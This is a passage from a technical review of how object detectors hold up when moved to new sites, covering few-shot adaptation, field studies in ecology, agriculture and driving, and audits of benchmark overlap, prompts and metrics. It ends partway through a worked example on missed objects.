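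LAB-Det turns each example into text. A segmentation model outlines the object inside its box, and a captioning model describes it in a sentence that includes the class name. It describes one steel defect as an elongated dark grey streak with a rough texture. Grounding DINO then searches the test image for the phrases in that sentence, and the score for a class is the average score of its phrases. If the colour changes under water, the phrases about shape and texture can still match.

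| One example per class | UODD | NEU-DET |
|---|---|---|
| CD-ViTO | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Detic, fine-tuned | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Distill-cdfsod | 5.9 | no score |
| LAB-Det | 6.6 | 9.0 |

On NEU-DET, Grounding DINO scored 1.2 with plain class names, and the full method added 7.8 points. Much of this gain seems to come from better ranking. With only one box counted per image, descriptions raised average recall from 6.3 to 13.5, but with 100 boxes it rose only from 38.5 to 40.9. Grounding DINO was already proposing many of the right boxes but giving them low scores.

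The comparison does not isolate the benefit of text over fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models start from other detectors. A fairer baseline would be Grounding DINO fine-tuned on the same single example, which Zhang and colleagues did not include.

A final step adjusts the confidence of small boxes by taking a weighted sum of the scores from Grounding DINO and BLIP, another image-text model, with a weight of 0.02 for BLIP. Zhang and colleagues present this as a product of two experts, in which both models must agree, but a weighted sum doesn't require agreement. If Grounding DINO gives a box 0.30 and BLIP gives it zero, the result is still 0.294. This step raised the average precision for small objects from 4.4 to 4.7.

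Zhang and colleagues also argue, using the Ben-David bound, that language reduces the divergence between domains, but they did not measure that divergence. Their method has a practical advantage for the second shift, since no weights change and a person can read the description before using it elsewhere. But a description written from a bay photograph could mention the bay's colours or a half-buried shell. Testing whether that matters would require using the bay description on reef images.

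### Open-vocabulary detection in unseen domains

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Domain-Generalized Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, withhold the target domain from training. They train detectors with boxes for 48 COCO classes and test them on 17 other classes, known only by name, in corrupted images and in the six domains of COCO-O. They do no few-shot adaptation, even if one treats CLIP, which guides these detectors, as the pretrained model and COCO as the adaptation domain, because COCO supplies far more than ten boxes per class.

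The ranking on clean images poorly predicted the ranking on corrupted ones. DQUO scored 39.2 on clean COCO images and 14.7 under corruption, while Baron scored 34.0 and 19.3. These scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for the new classes only. The results for RALF and Object-centric OVD need checking because their scores are identical on 12 of the 15 corruptions even though their clean scores differ by 4.7 points.

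Xu and colleagues argue that classes known only by name are especially fragile, because the detector finds them by matching image features to text, and a change in appearance disturbs that match. Their direct evidence is a pair of attention maps for a person (a class with training boxes) and an elephant (a class without them). When frost covered the image, attention to the person spread out but stayed roughly on the body, while attention to the elephant moved towards the background and the frost. The hypothesis is reasonable but thinly supported, because the main results do not include the 48 trained classes for comparison.

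Their method, PICA, adds an extra loss to Baron's training. It makes altered copies of the training images and teaches the detector to match each region to the same point in the text space in both the original and the altered copy. Training starts with regions that match clearly. PICA scores each region by subtracting the similarity of the correct match from that of the closest wrong one, and uses regions with lower scores first. A region with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 gets −0.3 and comes early, while one with 0.6 and 0.55 gets −0.05 and comes later. PICA also delays regions whose correct match is very weak.

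| Detector | Clean COCO | Corrupted COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 34.0 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| PICA | 37.5 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

PICA scored higher in all three tests, and the scores from three training runs on the corrupted images differed by far less than its 1.4-point lead. It also raised mAP on rainy street scenes from 40.2 to 42.4, but lowered mAP on tattoos from 10.0 to 7.2.

PICA's gain was larger on clean images than under either shift. Under corruption, Baron kept 57% of its clean score and PICA kept 55%. On COCO-O, Baron kept 54% and PICA kept 53%. PICA is therefore more accurate in most of these domains, but its accuracy falls at least as steeply when the domain changes.

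## Observations of detectors moved between real sites

Moving a wildlife detector to another valley changes the background, the light, the mix of animals and sometimes the camera. Researchers have measured the effects of such moves with wildlife cameras, in crop fields and on city streets. Most of these studies used conventional detectors with large training sets, so there is less evidence on open-set detectors adapted with few examples.

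### Camera traps at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or motion. Because it photographs the same spot for months, a model can learn the background along with the animals. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained on images taken on even days at ten sites, then tested on images taken on odd days at the same sites, so the season was the same in both. They also tested on nine new sites, and used one more new site to decide when to stop training.

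| Test | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN detector, mAP at IoU 0.5 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Same detector, most confident frame of each burst | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Species classifier, whole image, error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Species classifier, cropped animal, error | 8.1% | 19.6% |

At new sites, the detector lost seven points, while the classifier's error more than doubled. The detector's loss nearly disappeared when a burst of up to five frames counted as one test, because one clear frame is then enough. Cropping the image to the animal halved the classifier's error, but the error still more than doubled at new sites. A crop still contains some background, and the light and camera angle also differ between sites.

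Using four times as many images from the same sites raised the classifier's accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attributed severe failures in new regions to changed backgrounds and unfamiliar species. They proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on a smaller set of local images. Many projects now do this, with MegaDetector as the general detector. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found that cropping images to MegaDetector's boxes made classifiers less sensitive to changes in location.

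Accuracy at naming species still varies between sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) tested an unadapted BioCLIP 2, an image-text model trained on pictures of living things, on 546 camera traps. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The average over all the sites would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy at a new site.

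In a study from the United Kingdom, fine-tuning on local labels mainly taught a species classifier which names to use. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, paired MegaDetector with DeepFaune, a classifier from a French consortium, and fine-tuned DeepFaune on 28 British classes. On 20,212 images from a citizen-science project, the fine-tuned version scored 88.8% and the latest original 56.5%. But DeepFaune has a single class for squirrels, whereas the British labels separate red from grey. When Fergus scored both models on DeepFaune's coarser classes, the original got 91.4% and the fine-tuned version still got 88.8%. Training on about 150 cropped animals per class gave similar accuracy to the full training set, which was ten times larger.

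It is hard to tell whether the seven-point detection gap of 2018 has narrowed, because most newer studies measure naming rather than detection and use different cameras and species. But open-set pretraining has not replaced training on camera-trap images. *The SA-FARI Dataset* (2025) tested SAM 3 on camera-trap videos and got the best results after fine-tuning it on videos from the same dataset.

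### Wheat heads in other countries

Plant breeders count wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the stalks, to estimate yield. David, Madec and colleagues (2020) combined images from many research groups in *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset*. They report that the images vary in observation conditions, wheat variety, growth stage and the direction the heads point.

*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes iWildCam, split an expanded version of this dataset by country. It scores detectors by accuracy at a fixed IoU threshold, averaged over acquisition sessions (each a single combination of place, time and sensor). A conventional detector scored 77.1 on new images from the sessions it had trained on and 49.6 on images from new countries. Adding images from those countries to the training data raised the 49.6 to 63.3, so about half of the 27.5-point drop came from the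 lack of local training data. The rest remained, though a larger local training set might have reduced it.

*Few-Shot Adaptation of Grounding DINO for Agricultural Domain* (Singh, Bidese Puhl and colleagues, 2025) applies Grounding DINO, an open-set detector, to the original wheat dataset and several others. The method removes the model's text encoder and replaces its output with four trainable vectors per class, starting from random values. Everything else stays frozen, so this is a form of prompt tuning. The table gives the average mAP over ten random draws of training images.

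| Labelled images | Wheat heads | Sugar beet and weeds | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (class names only) | 10.2 | 26.5 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 20.8 |
| 24 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

Adapting the detector with one image tripled its score on wheat. At the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, the score rose from 22.8 to 74.0, so the detector was finding most of the heads, though its boxes fitted loosely. Wheat is easy to adapt to with one image because there is only one class and a field contains many heads. On the insect dataset, most images show only one or two of the six classes, and adapting with a single image made the detector worse than using class names alone.

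These results show how quickly a few labels can improve an open-set detector on real farm images, but not how the detector would perform in a new country. Singh, Bidese Puhl and colleagues drew the examples at random from the whole training set and reported one average over the whole test set, with no scores by country. They do not say which countries the examples came from. A random set of 24 images may cover several countries, unlike a farmer's own 24 images, which would probably all come from one farm.

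### Weeds in cotton and soybean fields

A study of weed detection from drones comes closer to the survey team's problem, although it uses a conventional detector. In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) trained Faster R-CNN on weeds in one crop and tested it in another. Drones took the cotton and soybean images from the same height in the same region of the United States. A third dataset, CottonWeedDet12, contains ground-level photographs.

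The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The 5-image and 25-image columns show the score after fine-tuning on that many labelled images from the new field. The last column shows the score of a detector trained only on that field's full training set, after the usual COCO pretraining.

| Trained on → tested on | No local labels | 5 images | 25 images | Local detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
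| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 37.4 |

In the soybean field, 25 labelled images were enough for the cotton detector to match the one trained there, and even the detector trained on ground-level photographs closed most of the gap. In the cotton field, however, 25 images barely helped. Training on the full cotton set raised the soybean detector's score to 35.1, so the task was learnable, but only with far more labels.

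The change of crop alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Something about the cotton images or their labels must make them harder. A wider variety of weeds could be the reason, since the soybean labels cover only pigweed, but Prabhakar and colleagues did not test this.

When a detector moved from cotton to soybean, two methods that adapt it with unlabelled images from the new field lowered its score from 57.8, one to 50.3 and the other to 42.8. Five labelled images were therefore much more useful. Results varied in other moves. For example, one method raised the score from 4.1 to 16.7 when the detector came from a small drone dataset.

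The adaptation used more labelled images than the column headings indicate, because Prabhakar and colleagues saved several versions of each detector during training and chose the one that scored best on labelled validation images from the new field. Results also depended on which five images they drew, with a standard deviation across draws of 11.4 points for the detector trained at ground level.

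### Driving in another city

Many driving datasets contain several cities, but the usual tests mix them. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard protocol for nuScenes, a dataset from Singapore and Boston, uses both cities for training and for testing. The paper proposes training on Singapore alone and testing on Boston.

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) compared five driving datasets by training a 3D car detector on each one and testing it on all five. Cars differ in size between countries, so the study also adjusted the training data to the typical car size in the new location, which requires size statistics but no labelled images. After this correction, a detector trained on KITTI, a German dataset, still had a lower average precision on moderately difficult cars in Waymo, an American dataset, than a detector trained on Waymo itself (55.3 compared with 67.9).

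Track 6 of the 2026 AI City Challenge asked teams to detect ten kinds of road user in traffic-camera images from a city absent from the training data. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which scored 47.53 mAP, compared with 23.24 for the team's baseline. Much of the improvement came from larger models and higher image resolution. Replacing the smallest model with the largest and increasing the resolution added 7.6 points, and raising the resolution again at test time added 4.1.

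Pham and colleagues also found that the smallest model scored higher after one epoch of training than after eight (26.72 against 23.24). They conclude that longer training makes a detector memorise the city it was trained on. The competition results cannot confirm this, because the test set mixes images from both cities. *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), which describes another entry, reports that the organisers did not disclose statistics for each city. A higher combined score could therefore come from better detection in the old city, the new one or both.

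Colour seems to have mattered little. Converting all images to greyscale, which removes colour differences between cameras, raised the score from 45.71 to 46.63, a gain smaller than the unexplained variation between similar runs. For example, when Pham and colleagues raised the training resolution in steps from 880 to 1,080 pixels, the score went from 46.29 to 42.95, then to 45.18 and 47.53.

### Harder images or the wrong training data

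A detector's score at a new site can be misleading without the score of one trained there for comparison. The cotton detector scored higher in the soybean field (57.8) than in the cotton field (37.4), but still 19 points below a detector trained on soybean images.

As in the earlier example of the bay and the reef, we can separate the two causes of a loss between an old place, A, and a new place, B, by using a detector trained at B. The last two columns below give m(A→A) − m(B→B) and m(B→B) − m(A→B). The rows use different metrics, so figures can be compared only within a row.

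| A → B | m(A→A) | m(A→B) | m(B→B) | Harder images | Origin of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds, cotton → soybean | 37.4 | 57.8 | 76.8 | −39.4 | 19.0 |
| Weeds, soybean → cotton | 76.8 | 7.5 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 29.9 |
| Wheat, known → new countries | 77.1 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Cars, KITTI → Waymo | 68.9 | 55.3 | 67.9 | 1.0 | 12.6 |
| Cars, KITTI → nuScenes | 68.9 | 12.5 | 21.2 | 47.7 | 8.7 |

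The KITTI detector loses 56 points on nuScenes and 14 on Waymo, but the origin of the training data accounts for less of the loss on nuScenes. Most of the nuScenes loss would remain for a detector trained on nuScenes. The label "harder images" is approximate, because the figure also includes differences in the size and quality of the training sets. In the wheat row, the local detector also trained on images from the old countries.

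Beery and colleagues trained no detector at the nine new sites, so their 2018 camera-trap results can't be used to separate the effect of moving a detector from the difficulty of the new sites. Some of the seven-point drop may have occurred because animals were harder to see there.

### Which changes a few labels can correct

The 2018 camera-trap study covered a single region, and its two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so the extra errors at new sites probably came mostly from the background, light and camera position. None of the field studies shows directly that a few labels can correct for a changed background alone. The soybean results come closest, but the crop, the weeds and the size of the weeds in the image could also differ.

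The effect of a change in viewpoint seems at least partly correctable. After adaptation with five images, the detector trained at ground level gained 35 points on drone images of soybean. Those images also included the local weed and crop, so adapting to the viewpoint may account for only part of the gain.

Differences in the objects themselves, such as car size, can sometimes be corrected for without labelled images. Wheat varieties and growth stages are harder to summarise in a few numbers. On the sugar-beet dataset, training on a single image lowered Grounding DINO's score by seven points. Singh, Bidese Puhl and colleagues attribute the drop to the growth stages missing from that image.

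Detectors need examples of each unfamiliar class. They can also locate objects correctly but name them wrongly. In *AgroGround*, Alshehhi, Han and Anwer (2026) trained a vision-language model on images of plant diseases and other farm problems from eight datasets. When they left a dataset out of training, the model placed boxes almost as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.424 instead of 0.440. But it chose the right name out of four for only 56.1% of images, down from 74.9%. The datasets differ in more than location, so this is only indirect evidence about moving detectors between farms.

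A few examples may help a detector most by correcting how it applies labelling rules. Without examples, Grounding DINO often drew one box around several bunches of grapes, or around a whole plant when the task was to find single leaves. One labelled image raised its score on leaves from 12.6 to 27.8, probably in part by showing it what counts as one object. People need such rules too. In the *AgroGround* study, agreement between two annotators rose from an F1 of 0.755 to 0.789 after a clearer rule for marking single lesions or whole leaves and a second round of labelling.

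Learning a labelling rule, such as giving each scallop in a cluster its own box, should still help after the second shift, unlike learning about the bay's sand. The field studies do not separate these two kinds of gain, but a team could estimate the gain from labelling rules by counting how many zero-shot errors are boxes around groups or parts of objects.

### Few sites and unpublished failures

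The number of independent places matters more here than the number of images. Beery and colleagues tested on more than 23,000 images from new locations, but these came from only nine cameras. The cotton and soybean comparison has one dataset for each crop, and the 2026 traffic competition has one new city. With so few places, one unusual field or camera can determine the result.

Researchers have begun to record how sites differ. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) labels underwater images by appearance, scene composition and camera position relative to the scene, and reports that detector accuracy and the quality of human labels both varied between these groups. A low score at a murky site may therefore partly reflect poor labels. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a study of night-time camera traps in Japan, notes that researchers lack a way to test changes of region, camera placement,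 image type and lighting together on one dataset.

There is less evidence for marine surveys. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) reports that ecologists have no evidence-based guidance on how many labelled samples a new site needs, and that no multi-dataset benchmark tests transfer between marine habitats.

Published studies probably also overstate how well detectors work at new sites, because a team that abandons a detector after a poor trial has little reason to write a paper about it. When poor results are published, they may get only a single sentence. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) mentions that the available version of MegaDetector v6 performed worse than another version on an internal test set, but gives no figures. Fergus used MegaDetector v6 in the British study, so anyone planning a similar project would want to know how much worse it was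 and at which sites.

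## Audits: where benchmark scores misstate real shift

With so few field results, anyone choosing a detector for a new site relies mostly on benchmark scores. A high score on unusual images may reflect robustness to change, or it may reflect very similar images in the pretraining data. The choice of test images, prompt and metric can also make scores misleading. Researchers have audited image classifiers for these problems more often than detectors.

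### Searching for copies of test images

An audit for overlap usually starts with a near-duplicate search. An image encoder turns every image into a vector, and the auditor finds the training image most similar to each test image. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched 20 splits of seven datasets this way, including COCO, OpenImages and LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They counted two images as identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more, and as nearly identical from 0.95.

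Ramos and colleagues found that every benchmark they examined had some of its test images in the pretraining datasets. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%. The true overlap may be larger, because their method, at the 0.95 threshold, caught only 16% of the copies they had flipped, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered to test it.

Before releasing CLIP, its developers checked its evaluation datasets for overlap with the training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a median overlap of 2.2% and a maximum of 21.5%.

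At typical rates, copies of test images in the training data cannot raise a score by much. If a share h of the test images has copies, and the copies make the model g points more accurate on those images, overall accuracy rises by h × g. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that about 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, have near copies in LAION. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches with copies, but 35% of those with no similar training image. Even if copying explained that whole difference, it would add only 0.031 × 34, or about one point, to overall accuracy.

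### Retraining without similar images

Training images that resemble test images are far more common than copies. Their effect is also harder to measure, because sketches with no close match on the web may be odd drawings that any model would find difficult. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed similar images from the training data and retrained CLIP from scratch.

For each test sketch, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch, so that the web data were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the drop, because an earlier step that halved LAION by removing redundant images had lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

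Ordinary models trained on ImageNet would score about 14% on the sketches if they matched CLIP's accuracy on photographs. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points before the deletion and 31 after it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that most of this advantage comes from the scale and diversity of the training data, though they did not test the two causes separately.

However, their method deletes a sketch of a dog only if it is very close to a test image, and leaves millions of sketches of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. Even with a strict threshold, the classifier labelled 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION as renditions, about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.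 After the 2023 experiment removed images similar to six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining dataset was still renditions.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifier accepted as photographs. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalising to new domains. The classifier's precision was 98%, so around a million of the images may not have been clear photographs. Those images would inflate the model's performance on renditions, so the true effect of removing all renditions from the training data could be larger.

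The two experiments are compatible. A model that has seen many drawings can recognise a new drawing without having seen one quite like it. That ability is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could recognise drawings after seeing only photographs. The survey team's problem is closer to this second case if the web contains few pictures of encrusted scallops.

COCO-O has the same weakness as a test of web-pretrained detectors, since its images come from the web and most show artworks or handicrafts. Mao and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to show that COCO-O is unlike COCO. FID compares the averages and spread of image features in two collections and is zero if they match. The FID from COCO is 132 for COCO-O and 41 for COCO-C. For a detector trained on web images, though, the relevant distance is from the web. Measuring how much of the large GLIP's effective robustness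 of +24.9 comes from familiar styles would require retraining it without artworks, as in the 2024 CLIP experiment.

### Overlap in detection data

Audits of detection data have been smaller. *MMATR-X* (2026) introduces a model pretrained on optical and radar images of the Earth and checks its pretraining data against the benchmarks. The only overlap it found was 160 test images from SARDet-100K, a radar dataset. Excluding them from the test lowered mAP by only 0.1 points. The duplicates came from an original dataset whose training and test sets already shared images, so a detector trained on SARDet-100K in the usual way may have seen some of its test images with their labels.

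The audit could not always establish whether pretraining and test images show the same place at a similar time, because many benchmarks publish no coordinates, dates or scene identifiers for individual images. This missing metadata matters more for the second shift than the 160 copies do. A search for duplicates would not flag two pictures of the same harbour taken a week apart, but using one for pretraining and the other for testing hardly tests a detector at a new site.

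*OV-VG* (2023), a benchmark for finding objects from text, attributes a substantial rise in Grounding DINO's score to overlap with its pretraining data. But the same pretraining also supplied many other examples, which could also have raised the score. Retraining without the shared images would separate the two effects.

A detector can also learn the test classes before adaptation without seeing any test images. Qiu and colleagues could not rule this out in NTIRE's open track. It happens even in the COCO-only track, which is meant to keep source and target classes separate, because CARPK's only class, "car", is also a COCO class.

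### When coverage is a real advantage

Overlap between training and test data does not always make a score misleading. A copied test image helps a model only on that image, but a model that has seen a thousand aerial images of car parks will probably do better on new ones. A company that wants to count cars in such images has no reason to prefer a detector that has never seen one. The score overstates robustness only when someone uses it to predict performance in conditions that the web does not cover.

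Suppose a model gets 69% on images with a close match in its pretraining data and 35% on the rest, as CLIP did on sketches. If 80% of the benchmark images have close matches, the model scores 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 35 = 62%. The same model scores 38% at a site where only 10% of the images have close matches. Both scores are correct for the images tested.

### Test sets used twice

In their 2026 report, Qiu and colleagues call the three NTIRE test datasets "previously unseen", but CARPK and CarDD were also test sets in 2025. The phrase may mean only that the datasets were absent from the development stage. Some text also seems to have carried over from 2025, since the scoring rules still list DeepFruits, which RUOD had replaced.

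The organisers kept the test images' labels secret, so teams could not train on them directly. Teams could still learn from the 2025 report which methods suited car parks and car damage. At least two teams, FDUROILab Lenovo and Manifold, competed in both years.

There is little sign that knowledge of the test set raised scores much. From 2025 to 2026, the best 10-shot score rose from 60.0 to 63.6 on CARPK and from 48.0 to 50.5 on CarDD, while the best 1-shot score on CarDD fell from 48.8 to 45.2. Better base models could explain the gains. Repeating the test on new car parks would show whether knowledge of the test set also contributed.

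COCO is much older, and its reuse may have shaped the design of detectors themselves. Robicheaux and colleagues found that YOLOv11 scores 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than its predecessor, YOLOv8, on COCO but at most 0.4 points higher on Roboflow100-VL, when both models are trained on the full training sets. They suggest that newer YOLO models may be overfitted to COCO.

Their own figures point to a more general explanation. Going from the smallest YOLOv8 to the medium one adds 12.9 points on COCO but 1.5 on Roboflow100-VL, about 0.12 points per COCO point. At that rate, YOLOv11's gains on COCO should add an average of about 0.2 points on Roboflow100-VL, and the actual average is 0.17. Gains on COCO therefore carry over about as weakly for YOLOv8 as for YOLOv11.

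### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

Sketches, tattoos and clip art are large shifts that detectors rarely encounter in use. Only 14% of COCO-O's images belong to its weather domain, the one closest to normal camera footage. Mao and colleagues did not create separate domains for small objects, occlusion, lighting or image quality, because others had studied them. Some of their images include these difficulties, but the results do not show how much each one lowers accuracy, which a survey team moving to a deeper, darker reef would need to know.

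A larger visual change does not reliably mean a larger loss of accuracy. COCO-C's FID, a measure of its visual distance from COCO, is less than a third of COCO-O's, yet conventional detectors lose 49.8% of their accuracy on COCO-C and 55.7% on COCO-O. A detector that handles a dramatic change of style may therefore still do poorly at a new site that looks only modestly different.

Few-shot benchmarks cover practical subjects, such as steel defects, medical scans and sea animals, but mostly don't test adapted detectors on a new site, sensor or season. Such tests are hard to add to existing datasets because the images lack coordinates and dates. Benchmark scores could therefore understate or overstate robustness to these changes. A detector might detect fish on a new reef better than in tattoos, or it might recognise every cartoon fish but still rely on the sand in the bay where its examples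 were photographed.

### LAION-C, a benchmark built to be unfamiliar

One response to overlap is to create images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in LAION, so good results on ImageNet-C, the classification counterpart of COCO-C, may reflect familiarity with such distortions. For *LAION-C*, they designed six artificial distortions, each with five levels of intensity, and applied them to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes.

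The table shows the accuracy of a large CLIP-based classifier before and after it trained on about 336,000 images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | covers parts of the image with patches of other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | rebuilds the image from bent line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
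| Geometric shapes | overlays circles, squares and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Like the locally trained detectors in the field studies, the last column helps separate harder images from unfamiliar ones. Stickers lowered the classifier's score by 75 points. Training on the distortion recovered 43 of those points, so at least that much of the loss occurred because the classifier lacked suitable training.

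The evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar is reasonable but not conclusive. Its FID from LAION is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The LAION-C paper also cites the benchmark's lower scores, but these are partly a result of its design. Distortions were chosen because they challenged existing models, and the highest level was strengthened until either people or a standard model could only guess.

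Web-scale models still did well on LAION-C. In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human on the six distortions overall, and were far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. This is hard to explain by familiarity and weakens the claim that web-scale robustness is only an illusion. Both this result and that of the 2024 CLIP experiment can be right, because the CLIP experiment measured a change of drawing style, while LAION-C mostly measures clutter and damage to the image.

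LAION-C tests whole-image classification with 16 classes. A detector also has to place boxes and ignore the background. The stickers in LAION-C images contain parts of other objects, which could cause false detections that a classification test doesn't measure.

### When accuracy in one domain fails to predict another

A detector's accuracy on ordinary images does not always predict its accuracy elsewhere, though people often assume it does. The 2023 retraining experiment is an unusually clear example. Removing images similar to the test sketches from CLIP's training data barely changed its accuracy on ImageNet photographs, from 68.7% to 68.3%, but lowered its accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, a loss that testing on photographs alone would not have revealed.

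Detector rankings can reverse under shift. In Mao and colleagues' results, Deformable DETR beats a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 encoder by 5.1 points on COCO but trails it by 0.6 on COCO-O. How difficult a dataset is also depends on the kind of model. Robicheaux and colleagues found that Grounding DINO and YOLO tended to score poorly on the same datasets. The vision-language models Gemini and Qwen also tended to score poorly on the same datasets as each other, but there was less overlap between the two groups. Another team's success at a similar site is therefore weaker evidence if that team used a different kind of model.

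Averages can hide such differences. Two entries in the open track of NTIRE 2026, KLETech-CEVI and Manifold, finished with almost equal scores of 159.8 and 159.4. On the underwater images of RUOD, however, KLETech-CEVI had a 10-shot mAP of 21.6, compared with 33.4 for Manifold. KLETech-CEVI offset this gap with better results on cars and car damage, which would not help a team that needs to detect scallops.

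The same thing can happen within one dataset. In the earlier two-site example, the detector misses 60% of encrusted scallops and 0.2% of clean ones. Suppose a new version misses 65% of encrusted scallops and 0.1% of clean ones.

| Version | Miss rate in the bay (1% encrusted) | Miss rate on the reef (30% encrusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80% | 18.1% |
| New | 0.75% | 19.6% |

The new version is better in the bay but worse on the reef. Separate miss rates for encrusted and clean scallops would have shown this before the move, if the bay's test set had enough encrusted scallops to measure their miss rate.

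### Which examples, and who chose the settings

A published few-shot score often averages over several draws of the labelled examples, but a team in the field has only one draw. Lee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.4 points across draws, so the average of ten draws has a standard error of 5.4/√10, or 1.7 points. If the spread on the team's own data is similar and roughly normal, about one team in six would score more than 5.4 points below the true average.

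A few well-chosen examples can improve a detector more than a larger number of random ones. In Robicheaux and colleagues' test on driving images, Detic scored 14.4 without examples, 16.6 with five random examples per class, and 17.2 with ten. It scored 18.3 with five examples per class chosen by fine-tuning the detector on several random sets and keeping, for each class, the examples that gave the best accuracy on separate validation images. This selection nearly doubled the gain from five random examples, but it used far more labels than the reported five per class.

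Training settings raise the same problem. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points between training runs, the best of 20 otherwise identical runs will be about 4.5 points above the average on a typical dataset. Competitors who can check their scores on a server may keep their best run. In NTIRE 2026, the 31 active teams made 696 submissions, about 22 each. The Roboflow100-VL baselines are a better guide in this respect because Robicheaux and colleagues did not adjust settings or prompts for each dataset.

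### Prompts and absent classes

An open-set detector's score also depends on which classes the tester names in the prompt. Chhipa and colleagues listed only the classes present in each image, which removes false detections of absent classes. Suppose 50 of 500 survey images contain one sea urchin each. The detector finds 40 of the urchins, reports 5 false ones in the same images and 45 more in the other 450. Its precision is 40/90, or 44%. If the prompt names urchins only for the 50 images that contain them, the 45 errors disappear and the same detector's precision rises to 40/45, or 89%.

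Robicheaux and colleagues measured the effect on ODinW-13 and compared prompting methods on Roboflow100-VL. The Qwen2.5-VL scores come from the 7-billion-parameter version on ODinW-13 and the 72-billion-parameter version on Roboflow100-VL.

| Test and prompt | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ODinW-13, only the classes present | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| ODinW-13, all classes | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| Roboflow100-VL, all class names in one query | 5.4 | 13.3 |
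| Roboflow100-VL, one query per class | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Roboflow100-VL, class names with written instructions | 7.4 | 6.1 |

Leaving out absent classes raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 12.2 points and Gemini's by 8.2, which reversed their order. Detailed instructions helped one model and hurt the other, which reversed the order on Roboflow100-VL. The exact gap there is uncertain because one of the paper's tables gives Gemini 13.3 with class names alone and another gives 5.6.

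Rewording prompts can be a fair way to adapt a detector, since users can write their own. QiFans's synonyms more than doubled Grounding DINO's score on RUOD but lowered its score on CARPK by 16 points. Without labelled images from the new site, a team cannot tell whether its own synonyms will raise or lower the score.

### mAP and missed objects

Even a fair mAP may not show how many objects the detector misses at the confidence cut-off in use, which is what matters for safety. Suppose an image contains four scallops and the user keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. An update changes the detector's output as follows.

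| Rank | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, correct | 0.90, correct |
| 2 | 0.80, wrong | 0.80, correct |
| 3 | 0.70, correct | 0.45, correct |
| 4 | 0.60, correct | 0.40, correct |
| 5 | 0.30, wrong | 0.30, wrong |

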